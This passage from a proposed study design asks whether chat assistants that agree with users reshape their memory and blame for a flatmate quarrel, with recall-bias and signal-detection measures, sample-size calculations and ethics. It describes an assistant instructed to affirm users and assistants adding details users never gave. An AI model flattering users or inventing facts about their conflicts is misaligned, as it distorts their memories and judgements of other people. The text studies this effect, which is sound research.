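Ibrahim and colleagues have already built the three kinds of assistant from one underlying model, with the same instructions about tone and format. The challenging version had the neutral version's instructions plus a hidden earlier exchange in which the user seemed to ask it to point out flaws and contradictions in their reasoning. This is milder than telling users their conduct was morally unacceptable, and closer to what a sensible friend might do. The team tested the assistants before the study, had a language model judge a sample of the conversations, and asked participants how much their assistant had validated or challenged them.

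For that last check, a new study could use the six-item scale that Yu and Rau developed. Participants rate, for instance, whether the assistant would have agreed even if the user had clearly been in the wrong. In Yu and Rau's study, these ratings broadly followed the intended levels of validation, from critical to "hyper-sycophantic". Researchers should also ask participants what they think the assistant's verdict was, since some will take a neutral reply as approval.

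The study has to separate the effect of agreement from the effect of new information. All three assistants would need instructions not to state any fact about the quarrel that the user hadn't given. They will sometimes do so anyway, so coders should list every detail the assistants add. If an assistant mentioned shouting and Becky hadn't, the later tests could check whether she now remembered it.

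### When to ask

Participants would answer questions before the chat, just after it, and 2, 6 and 40 weeks later. These delays match those of McGregor and Holmes, but following the same people throughout would test whether a slant in memory appears between two and six weeks and later fades. A single follow-up at four weeks could miss the change or catch only part of it.

Testing Becky's memory before the chat makes her retell the conflict, which might change her later answers. To check for this, researchers could have everyone rate blame before the chat but give only a random half of each group the full memory test at that point. McGregor and Holmes checked the effect of early blame ratings in a similar way and found none, but with only about 50 students in each half, they could have missed a modest one.

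### Scoring what people recall

At each session, participants would first sum up the quarrel in a sentence or two, before rating blame, so that they wouldn't shape the summary to fit their rating. They would then write down everything they remembered.

To score these recollections, independent raters would go through the recording beforehand and pick ten events that favoured the participant and ten that favoured the other person. In Becky's case, the months of dirty pans would favour her, and the apology would favour Lorna. The recall-bias index is the share of self-favouring events a person recalls minus the share of other-favouring events:

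recall bias = (self-favouring recalled ÷ 10) − (other-favouring recalled ÷ 10)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone who used the affirming assistant recalls 7 self-favouring and 3 other-favouring events. The index is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Someone who used the neutral assistant recalls 6 and 5, which gives 0.1. A score of zero means the person recalled both sides equally well, and a negative score means they recalled the other person's side better.

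Different memories can produce the same index. A person who recalls 4 self-favouring events and none of the others also scores 0.4, but has forgotten more than the person who recalled 7 and 3. Researchers should therefore report both shares as well as the difference. They should also choose events so that each set contains as many remarks by the participant as by the other person. People remember their own words better, so a set made up mostly of the participant's remarks would produce a slant even if the participant was not biased.

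Becky might also remember the apology and decide not to write it down. Specific questions after the free recall, such as what Lorna said before she shut her door, would help show whether Becky had forgotten the apology or left it out. A small payment for each correct detail, whichever side it favoured, would give people a reason to include the awkward ones.

### Recognition, and the difference between knowing and agreeing

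A recognition test asks people to accept or reject statements about the quarrel. McGregor and Holmes used only false statements, so they couldn't tell whether a student who accepted many of them had a poor memory or was inclined to say yes. A test that mixes true and false statements can separate the two.

Accepting a true statement is a hit, and accepting a false one is a false alarm. Signal detection theory, a standard method for analysing such answers, converts each rate into a z-score, its position on a normal curve. A rate of 50% has a z-score of 0, 80% has one of 0.84 and 20% has one of −0.84. Two measures follow:

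d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½ × [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

Sensitivity, or d′, measures how well someone tells true statements from false ones. Response bias, or c, measures how readily they say yes. c is zero for someone who favours neither answer and negative for someone who favours yes. The following results are invented.

| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
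| Person A | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |
| Person B | 80% | 40% | 1.09 | −0.29 |
| Person C | 87% | 29% | 1.68 | −0.29 |

A and B accept the same share of true statements, but B accepts twice as many false ones. A test that counted only hits would give them the same score. C tells true from false as well as A does, but accepts more false statements because C says yes more often to both kinds.

Researchers would calculate both measures separately for statements that favour the participant and statements that favour the other person. If people who used the affirming assistant scored like C on the statements that favour them and like A on the rest, the assistant would have made them more willing to accept any statement in their favour, but no worse at telling true statements from false ones. If they scored like B, the assistant would also have made them worse at telling true from false.

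The formulas don't fully separate memory from willingness. If agreement made every flattering statement feel more familiar, c would fall just as it would if Becky had decided to give herself the benefit of the doubt. Short tests are also imprecise. With ten true statements, each answer changes the hit rate by ten percentage points, and a perfect score has no finite z-score. A common way to handle perfect scores is to add half a hit to the total and one to the number of statements, so 10 out of 10 becomes 10.5 out of 11, or 95%.

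For every statement they accept, participants would say whether it came from the quarrel, their own written account, the assistant or somewhere else. Brown-Schmidt and colleagues found that people in a conversation were right about 96% of the time when asked who had made a remark, but they were tested within the hour. The errors that matter here would probably take weeks to appear. Participants would also rate their confidence in each answer. Researchers should average these ratings only over memories that people report, to avoid the problem with the confidence scores in the robbery experiment.

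### Blame, and what happens when people see the recording

Participants would rate their own conduct and the other person's fault separately, because an assistant might change one and not the other. Half of them, chosen at random, would rate blame before the memory tests, and the other half would rate it after, in case either task affects the other.

To test the prediction that affirmation affects blame more than memory, researchers would have to put both effects on a standardised scale and test the difference between them in the same people. Finding a statistically significant effect on blame but not on memory isn't enough, because the two effects could still be almost the same size.

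At the end of the 40-week session, a random half of each group would watch the recording of their own disagreement while the other half watched something unrelated. Everyone would then rate blame again. Unlike McGregor and Holmes's version, this test could show whether watching the recording reduces the effect. This step has to come last because seeing the recording would spoil any later memory test.

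Participants who watched it would also say what they thought the ambiguous remarks meant. Suppose Becky hears the electricity remark again, calls it a dodge and still blames Lorna. Her verdict may be shaping how she interprets the remark. If she calls it a fair point but blames Lorna just as much, her verdict probably doesn't depend on the remark.

### How many people

A study needs about 393 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a standardised difference of 0.2 between two groups at the usual 5% significance level. If 16% drop out, it has to start with 468 per group, or 2,340 people across five groups. If each pair supplies one participant, the study needs 2,340 recorded disagreements.

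The 16% comes from the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which 15.7% of people with an assistant didn't complete all twelve sessions, despite a bonus for finishing. When McGregor and Holmes e-mailed students after forty weeks, without paying them, only 55% replied. At that rate, 468 people per group would shrink to about 257, enough to detect a difference of about 0.25. To keep 393 per group, a study would have to start with about 715.

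A blame rating from before the chat can make up some of the loss. If it correlates at 0.6 with the later rating, controlling for it reduces the number of people needed by about 36%, to 252 per group. The re-exposure test needs many more people because it compares two differences. Detecting a 0.2 change in the gap between two groups takes about four times as many people in total as detecting a 0.2 gap. Realistically, that part of the study could detect only a large effect.

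The true difference may also be smaller than 0.2. The 1,099-person study of blame could probably have detected an immediate effect of that size but found no effect. A new trial would add most by measuring memory and by measuring blame after a delay. A null result could also be useful. With 393 people per group and an observed difference of zero, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.14 to +0.14, which would rule out all but a small effect.

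### What could go wrong

Participants can easily guess what the researchers expect if an assistant tells them they were right and they then have to rate how right they were. At the two-week session, McGregor and Holmes told their students that they wanted to know how memorable the materials had been. Researchers could similarly present a new study as a test of chat assistants and, at the end, ask participants what they thought it was about. The people who score the recollections shouldn't know which group each writer was in.

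Every memory test is also a retelling that can introduce false details, as the first test in the robbery experiment may have done. Each session should therefore use new false statements, and some participants should skip the two-week session so that the six-week session is their first delayed test. Even questions that suggest no answer may affect memory. *Reappraising a Parent can Occur With Non-suggestive Questions* reports that such questions can lead people to reassess a parent, and can change how they feel and how they remember having felt.

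Dropout distorts the comparison more if it differs between groups. People who have just heard an assistant question their conduct may not want to come back, and those who do may be unusually open-minded. Ibrahim and colleagues found no significant difference in dropout between their groups. McGregor and Holmes checked that the students who replied at 40 weeks resembled the full sample in age, sex and what they had remembered at six weeks. A new study should make both checks, and analyse people in the groups they were assigned to, whether or not they finished the chat.

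The partners will also go on living together, and they may make up, quarrel again or tell friends, all of which can change their memories more than one chat did. Random assignment should spread these events evenly between the groups at first, but the assistant may influence them too. If the affirming assistant made Becky less likely to talk to Lorna, Becky would have fewer chances to hear about the apology. Any resulting difference in her memory would be an effect of the assistant, but not evidence that agreement had altered the memory directly. Participants should report at each session whom they have talked to about the quarrel.

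### The people in the quarrel

Lorna has to consent as well, since the recording is of her and the experiment may affect how her flatmate treats her. Researchers shouldn't recruit people who are afraid of the person they live with. A challenging assistant could harm them by asking them to consider their own part in the conflict, when an affirming one might be right. McGregor and Holmes told students not to choose traumatic incidents, which is a sensible minimum.

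Leaving people for 40 weeks with a verdict from an assistant instructed to agree with them would be hard to justify. Researchers could tell everyone at the start that the assistants differ in how readily they agree. This might weaken the effect, but the reduction may be slight, because explicit warnings made no significant difference to people's judgements in the 2026 experiment on warning labels. After the last session, researchers would explain the study in full and offer help if watching the recording had reopened the argument.

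Recordings of people arguing at home also need careful handling. Semeniuk and Riesch advise researchers to repeat their privacy assurances at every session, because one child in their study still thought the team might judge what it saw.

### What chat logs can add

Companies that run assistants have many real conversations about quarrels, which are more realistic than any experiment. With users' consent, researchers could use these conversations to see how often an assistant agrees, what it adds to a story, and how a person's account changes when they return to the same quarrel weeks later. If Becky first typed "we argued" and a month later typed "she shouted at me", researchers might find in the log that the assistant was the first to mention shouting.

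But a chat log records only what someone typed about the quarrel, so it can't show whether Lorna shouted, or whether Becky remembers the apology but left it out. People who return to a subject are probably still angry about it, so their later accounts won't be representative of people who made up and never mentioned it again. Agreement in real chats isn't random either, because people with a stronger case or a more slanted story will get more of it.

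Logs would be more useful if researchers combined them with the experiment. They would have the recording, the opening account and every reply, so they could follow a detail from the quarrel to the chat to the memory test at six weeks. If the apology was in the recording but missing from Becky's opening account, the assistant couldn't have caused that omission. If she mentioned the apology on Tuesday but no longer remembered it six weeks later, her case alone wouldn't show why. The researchers would have to check whether people with the affirming assistant forgot such details more often than people with the neutral one.
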